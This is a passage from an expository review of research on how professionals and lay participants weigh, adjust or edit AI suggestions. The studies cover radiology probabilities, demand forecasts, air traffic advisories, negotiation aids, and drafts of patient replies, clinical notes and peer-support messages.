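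Most of the radiologists saw different patients in each condition. To see how one person's judgement of the same patient changes, the researchers had 33 radiologists in Vietnam assess 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. The AI, a 2019 image model called CheXpert, agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have done better than either alone.

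Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and fell when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to radiologists treating the AI's probability as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they were reading. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who interpreted the AI's evidence correctly but underweighted it would adjust her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, so the AI would help her less than it could without making her judgement worse.

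Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure comes from the same shadow, so she should compare it with the figure the AI usually gives for X-rays that look like this to her. If that is 50%, then 30% is surprisingly low, and she should lower her estimate. But she may instead compare the 30% with the 20% of patients who have the condition, take it as further evidence of disease, and raise her estimate.

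The data fit this account. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, while an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the average gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, ignoring it would push the radiologist in the right direction but not too far, and the AI reduced the gap by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, the push would be in the right direction but possibly too far, and the gap rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel out.

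### Two routes to the same answer

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, but for a different reason from the fact-checkers. Comparing the two reasons requires a way to combine probabilities, and the standard method is to multiply odds. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before anyone looks at it. A person's evidence, on its own, puts the probability that it is true at 65%, and independent evidence from an AI, on its own, puts it at 30%. The odds are 65 to 35 and 30 to 70, which multiply to about 0.8 to 1. That is a probability of 44%, so the person should lean towards "false".

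Raising the odds to a power above 1 exaggerates the evidence, and a power below 1 plays it down. The fact-checkers behaved roughly as if they raised their own odds to the power of 1.6 and the AI's to 0.8. The radiologists' powers were 0.88 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. In this example, both sets of powers give a final probability of about 58%, so both people would wrongly lean towards "true", the fact-checker mainly because she exaggerates her own evidence and the radiologist mainly because of discounting the AI's.

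The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and the method of estimation. The radiologists' own answers also don't quite fit this explanation, since only 16% of those surveyed at the end thought the AI was inaccurate. They may have respected it as a tool and still felt unable to act on a bare percentage that conflicted with what they could see.

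As in the fact-checking experiment, dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI worked better than combining their judgements on each one. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide cases of airspace opacity, a lung abnormality, given the cost of a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis is serious enough, the best arrangement involves a radiologist in about half of the cases, usually without showing her the AI's figure. But 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and a group that learned to allow for the overlap would benefit much more from it.

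Both experiments gave people a single probability for a yes-or-no question. A probability has no separate parts to keep or replace, so the results apply less directly to an air traffic controller who keeps the suggested aircraft but changes the angle.

### Knowing something the machine does not

The clinical history brought radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to the panel's, whereas the AI's probabilities brought them no closer. The history was private information because CheXpert had no access to it.

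Private information changes how much weight the operator should give the machine's suggestion from case to case. The formula at the start of this section gives a single weight because it treats the machine's errors as equally large on every occasion. If the operator knows about an event missing from the machine's data, she knows that this suggestion is likely to be off, and often in which direction, so she should depart from it a long way. She should stay close to it when she has no such information.

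Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting.

Always averaging a suggestion equally with one's own estimate can be less accurate than choosing between them case by case. In a hypothetical example, a canteen manager has a program that forecasts 200 meals every day. The canteen actually needs 200 meals on ordinary days and 250 on days with an event nearby, but the program's data don't include events. The manager knows about the events and expects 180 meals on ordinary days and 260 on event days. If she averages the two forecasts, she orders 190 meals on ordinary days, which is 10 too few, and 230 on event days, which is 20 too few.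 She would do better to use the program's forecast on ordinary days, when it is exactly right, and her own on event days, when it is only 10 meals too high.

No other constant weight works for both kinds of day. A weight of one-sixth on the program would give exactly 250 meals on event days, but only about 183 on ordinary days. A manager's average weight also doesn't show how accurate she is. A manager who copies the program on half the days and ignores it on the other half also has an average weight of 0.5, but if she chooses the right days, her total error is a third of what it would be with a weight of 0.5 every day.

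In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants showed the expected bias, following the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The finding can be consistent with Himmelstein and Budescu's evidence that people sometimes decline a suggestion, sometimes adopt it and sometimes compromise. Someone who does all three isn't using a constant weight, but both results can be true if the switching has little to do with what people know. For example, a manager who declined suggestions on random days would give them widely varying weights but would still, on average, treat event days and ordinary days alike.

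### Saying what the machine has used

Combining the two is difficult partly because an operator may not know which of her facts the program lacks. If the canteen's program suggests 200 meals and the manager knows about a concert, she can't tell whether the 200 already allows for it. Adding 50 meals would be right if the program left the concert out, but would count the concert twice if the program included it. Adding 25 is an understandable response to that doubt.

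Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a remedy they call feature transparency, which tells users what information the algorithm uses but not how it turns that information into a prediction. A manager who reads that the program uses past sales, the day of the week and the menu can see that it leaves out the concert. In the second experiment, feature transparency helped people tell when and how to depart from the algorithm, and reduced prediction error by 25%.

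A third experiment tried to stop people from averaging at all. It encouraged them to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%. In the canteen, the manager would start from the 200 meals and estimate only how many extra meals a concert brings. Her mistaken belief that ordinary days need 180 meals would then have no effect on the order. The order could still be wrong if she misjudged how many meals the concert adds.

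The radiology experiment suggests a limit to this remedy. The researchers told participants that the AI used only the X-ray, so the radiologists could know that it had not used the clinical history. They still treated the AI's reading of the X-ray as independent of their own. An operator can tell from a list of inputs what information the machine lacks, but not how much of what she believes is already reflected in its answer.

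### Adjusted forecasts in companies

Company forecasters have adapted machine suggestions for decades, and their records show how people use private information outside the laboratory. In a typical supply-chain company, software produces a statistical forecast for each product, and a demand planner may then change it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances such as promotions. The planner usually doesn't make her own forecast first, so researchers can't calculate a weight of advice. Instead, they compare both the software's forecast and the adjusted one with actual sales.

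*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust the software's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when the number just looks slightly wrong. Small changes without new information add error. For example, if the software's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 10 units and the planner adds unrelated tweaks with a spread of 5, the resulting errors have a spread of 11.2.

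The direction of the adjustment also mattered. Fildes and colleagues found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction, which they interpreted as a general bias towards optimism. Planners may also have another motive, since one who fears running out of stock has a reason to prefer a high forecast even if she doesn't believe it. Whatever the motive, planners are usually tempted to adjust upwards, so they may need better evidence before they adjust downwards.

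Planners at some companies also changed forecasts so often that exceptional circumstances can hardly explain every adjustment. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin report that planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the forecasts, while those at a retailer changed about 8%.

A later analysis of more data was less favourable to the planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though results differed between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically helped, particularly when large.

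The same analysis found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked when they changed its forecasts. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or of little predictive value. In a summary of the work, Fildes and Goodwin cite a large error in the previous forecast as one reason for adjusting. A planner may correct the software this month because it missed badly last month, although one miss can be bad luck and is a poor guide to the next forecast.

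This weakens the most natural argument for adapting a suggestion, that the person on the spot knows more. She may well know more, but the records suggest that her changes often don't reflect it. Some of the errors these changes introduced were systematic, and the adjusted forecasts improved when Fildes and colleagues applied a statistical correction for bias.

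## Control, responsibility and fit with one's own methods

People change machine suggestions even when they could safely copy them. Planners at one food manufacturer changed 91% of their software's forecasts, which private information can hardly explain. People may do this because they want a say in the outcome, expect to answer for it, have their own way of solving the problem, or have a goal that the designers didn't build into the machine.

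Some of these changes improve the result, and others only make the operator more comfortable. Suppose software suggests a safe turn of 20 degrees, and an air traffic controller changes it to an equally safe turn of 15. If she does so because she likes to decide for herself, the traffic is no better off. But her change is an improvement if she makes it to get the aircraft to its destination sooner and the software accounts only for safety.

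### Keeping control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could change its forecasts. Their earlier experiments had shown that people who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to go back to human forecasts, even after seeing the human make larger ones.

In the first of three experiments, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student, and they knew that a statistical model using the same facts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before they began, three of the four groups had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $5. Only 32% chose the model in the group that couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% in the group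 that could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% in the group that could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could adjust the model's output. When they couldn't change it, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Those who chose the model adjusted by less than the limit on average, by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles respectively.

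People who think they can improve a model's forecasts even slightly should prefer a model they can adjust. But a two-percentile adjustment can only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so the option to make one should sway only people who were almost undecided. Yet it raised the share of people who chose the model by 21 percentage points. People therefore seem to value some control for its own sake and to care much less about how much they have.

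People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the forecasts of an earlier participant instead of an algorithm's. Allowing adjustments of up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the human's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

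Other researchers have found the same effect with different tasks. In Germany, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, asked 157 students to forecast a share price that averaged about €100. When the students couldn't change the algorithm's forecasts, 44% chose to use them, compared with 69% when they could change each one by up to €5. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals. In that study, 51% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions and 74% when they could. Some participants were also shown how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's predictions. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

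### Whether the changes help

The right to change forecasts can improve accuracy even if the changes themselves don't. In their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues first assigned 818 people to methods at random. Those who could change the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged, while those with a 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model. In a second round, people chose their own method, with these results:

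| Method in the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |

Combining these errors with the choices in the first experiment gives a rough idea of the effect. If 32% of people use an unchangeable model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 22.5. If 76% use a model that they can change by up to 10 percentiles, it falls to about 19.5. Nearly all of the gain comes from more people using the model. (The calculation is only illustrative, because the people who chose each method may have differed in skill.)

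Making everyone copy the model would reduce the average error further, to 18.2. The case for allowing changes therefore depends partly on whether operators can refuse to use the machine altogether and on how they react to having no say. People who had to use the model unchanged in the first round were less satisfied than those who could change it, and only 12% chose to use it unchanged in the second round, compared with 30% of the others. But the people who had to use it unchanged had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't learned how badly they might do.

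The bike-rental experiment had similar results. People who saw every prediction and could change it freely missed by 100 bikes on average, compared with 128 in the group that could only use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all. The model's average error was about 80, so most people would have done better by copying it. However, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Some were probably lucky, since each person made only 20 predictions, but others may have spotted the model's mistakes.

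People might leave a machine's suggestions alone if they could influence how it works, but the evidence is mixed. Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group decide how heavily the algorithm should weigh market sentiment, and 58% of that group chose to use it, compared with 44% for the fixed algorithm and 69% for the adjustable one. With about 52 people per group, either difference could be due to chance. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found that letting people select the training algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them change the input factors did not. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites evidence that forecasters who can choose and tune the model are more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. If so, other forecasters may make some of their adjustments mainly to have a say.

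### Answering for the result

The participants in these experiments stood to lose a few dollars or euros at most, and none of them had a supervisor to satisfy. People therefore want control even when they don't have to answer for the result, though responsibility may strengthen that wish.

An air traffic controller who lets two aircraft pass too close together has to explain what happened, whatever the software suggested. *Choose Your Agent* argues that professionals have good reason to keep control in such jobs, because handing over an important decision exposes them to blame for errors that nobody checked for. It adds that nobody yet knows how blame would be divided among the person, the algorithm and its developer. The argument is plausible, but the paper's experiment was an anonymous game and didn't test it.

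Responsibility could also make people copy AI suggestions more often. A controller who accepts a turn of 20 degrees from approved software can say that she followed the recommendation. If she changes it to 15 and something goes wrong, she has to defend the change. But if she doesn't understand why the software proposed the turn, she may find it easier to defend a solution she worked out herself.

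Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by giving everyone the same suggestions and requiring only some people to justify their decisions afterwards. None of the modification, air traffic or negotiation experiments described here did this. Even if the accountable people changed more suggestions, that alone wouldn't show a benefit. A controller who expects questions may check the advisory more carefully, which helps the traffic, but she may also make a token change just so that she can say she used her judgement, and the two changes could look identical on her screen.

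### Fit with one's own way of solving the problem

Experienced operators often have a settled way of handling a familiar problem. When two aircraft are on crossing paths, one controller may turn the first behind the second, while another does the reverse. Both solutions can be safe, but software that always proposes the first solution will seem sensible to one controller and odd to the other.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a machine's strategy and a person's. They tested its effect in simulations with 16 professional controllers. Controllers accepted advisories more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster when the advisories matched their own style.

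Each matching advisory was either an exact copy of a controller's own earlier solution or an average of several of that controller's attempts. Westin, Borst and Hilburn report in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that the controllers, who believed software had produced these advisories, still rejected 25% of them.

That paper describes a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. In the first week, each controller solved the same conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic scenarios that made the repetition hard to notice. In the third week, each controller saw the conflict again with an advisory, either in their own style or in a colleague's. Controllers knew that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, so they had no safety reason to refuse one.

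The researchers first asked whether controllers are consistent, because a controller who solves a conflict differently from day to day may reject last week's solution without distrusting software. The answer depended on what counted as the same solution. Only three of the 14 controllers always turned the same aircraft to the right, but 11 were consistent about whether the aircraft they moved first went behind or in front of the other. The remaining three chose each option twice.

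To estimate roughly how many rejections inconsistency could explain, suppose that each advisory repeats one of a controller's past solutions, picked at random, and that she rejects it if it differs from what she would do today. If only passing behind or in front counts, she would reject about 11% of advisories, too few to explain the original 25%. If the choice of aircraft and the direction of the turn both count, inconsistency could explain the full 25%.

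Controllers also described their own style inaccurately. Seven of them had consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody gave that answer, and four said they would send B behind A. A controller may therefore not recognise her own solution, even when it is copied accurately.

Bias against software is another possible explanation for the rejections. Five experienced controllers received advisories that the researchers attributed sometimes to a human controller and sometimes to automation. They accepted 19 out of 20, so the label could hardly have affected acceptance. But they rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, even though the solutions were the same under both labels. This suggests that the label had some effect on how they saw the advisories, although the sample is tiny. Two participants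 also said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of the 18 in a colleague's, but a difference of two is no evidence of an effect. Half of the trainees' advisories came with a display that showed more of the surrounding constraints. The trainees found the software's reasoning easier to understand with this display, but they did not accept more advisories. The evidence that fit affects acceptance therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

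The follow-up also gave controllers only two buttons, accept and reject, so a controller who disliked only the angle had to reject the whole advisory. The later simulations in Italy and Sweden, which tested personalised and more transparent advisories, avoided this by counting small adjustments separately. Controllers could also reshape the routes from NASA's Auto-Resolver, yet they left more than half of them unused. We can't tell why from that figure. Some routes may have clashed with a controller's style, and others may have had practical faults.

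Advice that fits a controller's own methods can help her do the task, because she has to keep watching the aircraft after she has turned it, and a familiar manoeuvre may be easier to check. The faster responses in the first experiment are consistent with this, but controllers may also have responded faster because they checked less. Air traffic control also has no agreed standard for the best solution, since the shortest path isn't always the most suitable. Westin and colleagues argue that the controller can be the best judge.

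But if the advisory is only as good as her usual method, switching to it takes attention without improving how the traffic is handled. If it is better, keeping to her own style prevents that improvement. She might accept personalised suggestions more readily, but they could also reproduce her mistakes, as Westin and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that controllers hand over traffic to one another and need to understand what the previous controller was doing, which is harder if everyone's software encourages a different style.

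### Goals the machine was not given

A suggestion that suits the machine's goal can be wrong for the operator's. For example, a program designed to recommend prices that maximise this week's profit might suggest charging more for umbrellas on the day of a storm. A shop manager who wants her customers to come back may choose a smaller increase. Her change lowers this week's profit, but it may be good for the shop.

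The negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* may contain an example. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the colours, and the players took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor proposed a move, which the player could send or change. A Coach commented on the player's own draft. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or stop it. All three used the same language model, with instructions that had made it bargain better than people in earlier tests.

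Players bypassed the AI for 45% to 57% of their offers, depending on the kind of help. When they asked the Advisor for a proposal, they sent it unchanged about 71% of the time. When they changed one, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37%. The average change was a reduction of just over half a chip, in trades of about 12 chips.

The paper interprets this caution as a way of preserving relations. Small, balanced trades can signal fairness and make others willing to trade again, so players may have given up some material gain for goodwill. In games with the Advisor, accepted trades that began with its help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, while those that players proposed on their own produced 2.68, about 16% less.

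However, nobody measured whether players wanted to preserve relations. Players appeared under names such as Bear and Bird, and the experiment lasted a single session, so goodwill was of little use later. They also had other reasons to bypass the AI, since the instructions didn't include any information on how well it bargained, and waiting for it took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn.

The players' edits also seem to have reduced the value of trades only slightly. Accepted trades that began with the Advisor's help were worth 3.20, compared with 3.29 for the Delegate's, which nobody could edit. The gap was larger for offers that players made on their own, which created an average gain of 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Softening the AI's proposals can't explain that gap, because these offers didn't involve the AI. It is also uncertain whether the Delegate helped groups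 at all. Groups with the Delegate gained more than groups without AI in an earlier experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% of players chose the Advisor and 19% the Delegate. Many who preferred the Advisor mentioned trust and control. According to the paper, the simplest explanation is algorithm aversion, since people accept a machine's help more readily when they can modify its output. The experiment is therefore better evidence that players want to keep control than that they want to protect relationships.

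The players' bonus depended only on the value they gained, so a fair but less profitable swap didn't help with the task as the researchers defined it. At work, the task may be broader. A buyer who negotiates with the same supplier every year has good reason to soften an aggressive offer, and scoring her on this year's price alone would wrongly count that change as a mistake.

### When a suggestion comes as a surprise

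An operator can weigh a suggestion against her methods and goals only if she can make some sense of it. If it is completely unexpected, she may look for the reasons behind it before deciding how to use it, or she may accept or reject it blindly. *Sensemaking and AI* (di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments on what leads people to do one or the other.

They explain this with frames, the expectations people use to interpret what they see. A shop manager, for example, may have a rule that a mild autumn means weak coat sales. While the rule works, she will tend to ignore a forecast that contradicts it, or interpret the forecast in a way that preserves the rule. If the rule has just failed badly, she needs something else to base her decision on, and the machine's suggestion is already available.

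In the first experiment, people whose frame had unexpectedly failed were more likely to accept AI suggestions blindly, but also more likely to put effort into explaining them. In both cases, the person had stopped relying on her old rule and turned to the AI's answer. Algorithm aversion is the reverse pattern, in which seeing a machine fail pushes people back towards human judgement.

In the second experiment, people thought aloud while they worked. After their frame failed, they tended to stop working on the original problem and try to explain the suggestion. They looked for reasons it might be right and neglected other evidence. di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting". Their third experiment provided evidence that these reactions can harm performance when the suggestion is wrong.

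Suppose the manager expected to sell 100 coats and the program suggests 160. If she asks why sales might reach 160, she may remember that a competitor is closing and that a cold spell is forecast. If she asks how many coats she will sell, she may also remember the 50 unsold coats that her regular customers passed over last month. Both questions take time and thought, so an observer could easily mistake the first for careful checking. But looking for reasons why a suggestion might be right protects her from a wrong one only if she also looks for evidence against it.

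## What people keep and change in machine-written drafts

Weight of advice can show how far a shop manager moved from 100 coats towards 160, but changes to a letter or a computer program can't be measured that way because text has no numerical scale. If a doctor rewrites half of a machine-written reply to a patient, researchers instead compare the draft with the version she sends.

### Comparing a draft with the final text

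The simplest way to measure use of the drafts is to have the software record whether the doctor inserted the draft or opened a blank reply. This doesn't distinguish a doctor who inserts the draft and deletes all of it from one who sends it unread. It also doesn't count cases where a doctor reads the draft, opens a blank reply and types the same advice.

Another method is to count the words that the two texts share. The result depends on which text's length we divide by. Suppose the doctor keeps 40 words of a 50-word draft and adds 60 of her own. She has kept 80% of the draft, but the machine wrote only 40% of the reply.

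Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the reply. To compare meaning, the researchers use a language model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists, and then calculate how close the two lists are.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a draft reads "Take the tablets with food", and two doctors change it:

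| Final reply | Draft's words kept | Words replaced | Same instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have your pills at mealtimes." | 0 of 5 | 5 | Yes |
| "Take the tablets without food." | 4 of 5 | 1 | No |

The first reply keeps the draft's content but none of its wording, so counting shared words would show no influence from the draft. The same count would make the second reply look like a near-copy, although it reverses the draft's advice. A measure of meaning would rate the first reply as similar to the draft, but it might well rate the second as similar too, because it and the draft are both about tablets and food.

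None of these measures shows whether the doctor kept the sound parts of the draft and changed the faulty ones, because that requires someone to judge which parts were sound.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who gave technical support by chat to customers of a large software company. Starting mostly in late 2020, some of these agents got an assistant that used an early GPT language model to suggest replies during the conversation. Agents could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

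The assistant's maker counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something highly similar. By this measure, agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of the monthly figures ranged from 23% to 50%. The measure includes suggestions that agents retyped with small changes, but it probably misses cases where an agent took the diagnosis from a suggestion and explained it in her own way.

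Agents followed more suggestions over time. Those with over a year in the job followed 30% at first and those with under three months followed 37%, but the two groups' rates had converged after five months. The third of agents who followed the fewest suggestions at first, less than 20%, raised their rate by at least half in that time. The third who followed the most stayed just above 50%.

The agents who followed the assistant more closely gained more from it. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided agents into five groups by how many suggestions they followed in the first month, the gain was about 10% in the lowest group and close to 25% in the highest. Following suggestions may have caused the larger gains, but the groups may also have differed in other ways. New agents, for example, benefited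 most from the assistant and followed it a little more at first.

The researchers examined how agents' habits changed over time. Agents who had ignored most suggestions began to follow more of them, which suggests that they came to find them useful. If they had had good reason to ignore the suggestions, they should have kept doing so. However, the most skilled agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although the assistant didn't make them more productive and slightly lowered their resolution rates and customer satisfaction. They may have found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one.

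Even the group that followed the fewest suggestions became about 10% more productive. Some of that gain may have come from the suggestions they followed, and some from ideas they put in their own words. The assistant also gave agents links to technical documents, which can help even those who write every word themselves.

### Replies to patients

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed the text of 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent over 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4, then a leading AI model, drafted an answer to each patient's message. Clinicians saw the draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank reply. They couldn't send the draft without opening it first.

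Clinicians started from the draft in 529 cases (58%). In 227 of those (43%), the final reply passed the researchers' threshold of a 10% word match with the draft. These 227 made up about a quarter of all replies, and their median overlap with the draft was 86%.

The 43% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers set the threshold with one overlap score, BLEU-1, and described the amount kept with another, ROUGE-1. Both scores are based on the words that the two texts share, but they divide by different totals. Among the 302 replies below the threshold, the median BLEU-1 score was 0.01, while the median ROUGE-1 score was 0.58. Drafts in this group had a median of 50 words and replies a median of 37, so neither the difference in length nor BLEU's usual penalty for short texts easily explains the gap. Replies that began blank had a median ROUGE-1 score of only 0.16. Many clinicians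 below the threshold therefore probably kept a good deal of the draft, and the true share who kept more than a tenth is likely to be higher than 43%.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also report that clinicians "adjusted" 18% of the words in replies above the threshold. That figure compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply, so a clinician who replaced every word with a different one would count as having adjusted 0%.

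The paper prints one draft alongside the reply the clinician sent. A patient who had recently had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician kept the three-week figure but told the patient to wait four weeks. She also named the test, said what would happen if the result was high, and added sympathy and good wishes. Her reply kept little of the draft's wording but did keep its main idea, which was to wait until the virus had gone. Her changes seem to draw on private information about the test and what she would do next.

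Use of the drafts varied widely between departments. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%. The model had the same instructions for every department, and these may have suited some kinds of question better than others, but clinicians weren't asked why they did or didn't use the drafts.

Hospitals in the United States reported lower use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, use rose to 35.8% after a follow-up added nurses, and clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These figures may not be directly comparable with the Dutch 58%. If a pilot counts every draft the system generates, a message the clinician answers by phone can lower the rate, even though she never had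 to choose between the draft and a blank reply.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later review that covers more of these pilots, found that clinicians made little use of drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. In one study that Hu and colleagues describe, examples showed physicians keeping the draft's pleasantries and changing its substance.

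### Facts in clinical notes, tone in peer support

Some clinics use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They grouped neighbouring changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more sentences, and labelled each edit by subject.

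| What the edit dealt with | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Style | 7.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one edit could have several labels. They aren't error rates, so they don't mean, for example, that 40% of the orders in drafts were wrong. The researchers chose notes that clinicians had edited, and they counted adding a missing detail the same way as correcting a wrong one.

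A medical note consists largely of orders, symptoms, drugs and diagnoses, so even random edits would mostly fall on those. The small share of style edits is therefore weak evidence that clinicians care mainly about facts. The examples are better evidence. One clinician changed a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency visit, or replaced "the medication" with the drug's name. These changes add or correct things a later reader would need to know.

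Clinicians probably make many of these edits because they have information the tool lacks. They have examined the patient and can read the medical record, which most of these tools don't have access to. Other edits look more like attempts to fit the draft to the clinician's own methods. Hand surgeons added measurements for each finger, and many clinicians turned long paragraphs into lists or numbered plans.

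Some edits have more than one plausible motive. Clinicians often softened a claim, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". The evidence may not have supported the stronger wording, or the clinician may not have wanted to be held responsible for it. Guo and colleagues had only the texts, so they couldn't determine why anyone made a change. They also didn't check whether the changes were correct, so an edit to a dose shows that the clinician disagreed with the draft or found it incomplete, but not that the new dose is right.

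Wording matters more when a message is meant to comfort someone. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), Sim, Lee and Choo asked 12 trained volunteers in Singapore to chat with an AI model playing a distressed client. After each of the client's messages, the volunteers saw three suggested replies: an open question, an expression of empathy, and reassurance or guidance.

Nine of the 12 volunteers used the suggestions. The mean adoption rate was 29.1%, and one volunteer's rate was 70%. Sim and colleagues counted 36 uses in all. Volunteers trimmed or added to a suggestion in 21 of them, combined several in nine, and sent one unchanged in only six, so a measure that counted only exact copies would have missed five-sixths of the uses.

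The volunteers mostly said they made changes for tone, clarity and their own voice. Some thought the suggestions sounded like a textbook or offered comfort before the volunteer had built any rapport. One worried that saying "I'm here for you" too early could make the client dependent. Others compared the suggestions with replies they had already composed, which doesn't show in the text. Some suggestions also came too late, after the volunteer had written or sent a reply, so a low adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean that volunteers disliked the suggestions.

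Changing a suggestion to sound more like oneself doesn't guarantee a better reply. Six mental health professionals who reviewed the chats found that volunteers had missed signs of distress and given advice too early. The professionals didn't compare edited replies with unedited ones, so we can't tell whether keeping more of the suggestions would have prevented some of these mistakes.

### Code

Programmers can accept a suggestion and then rewrite it, so the acceptance rate overstates how much of the machine's code they keep. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports both acceptance and rewriting. For the study, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 experienced developers through 246 real tasks on software projects the developers had worked on for an average of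 five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

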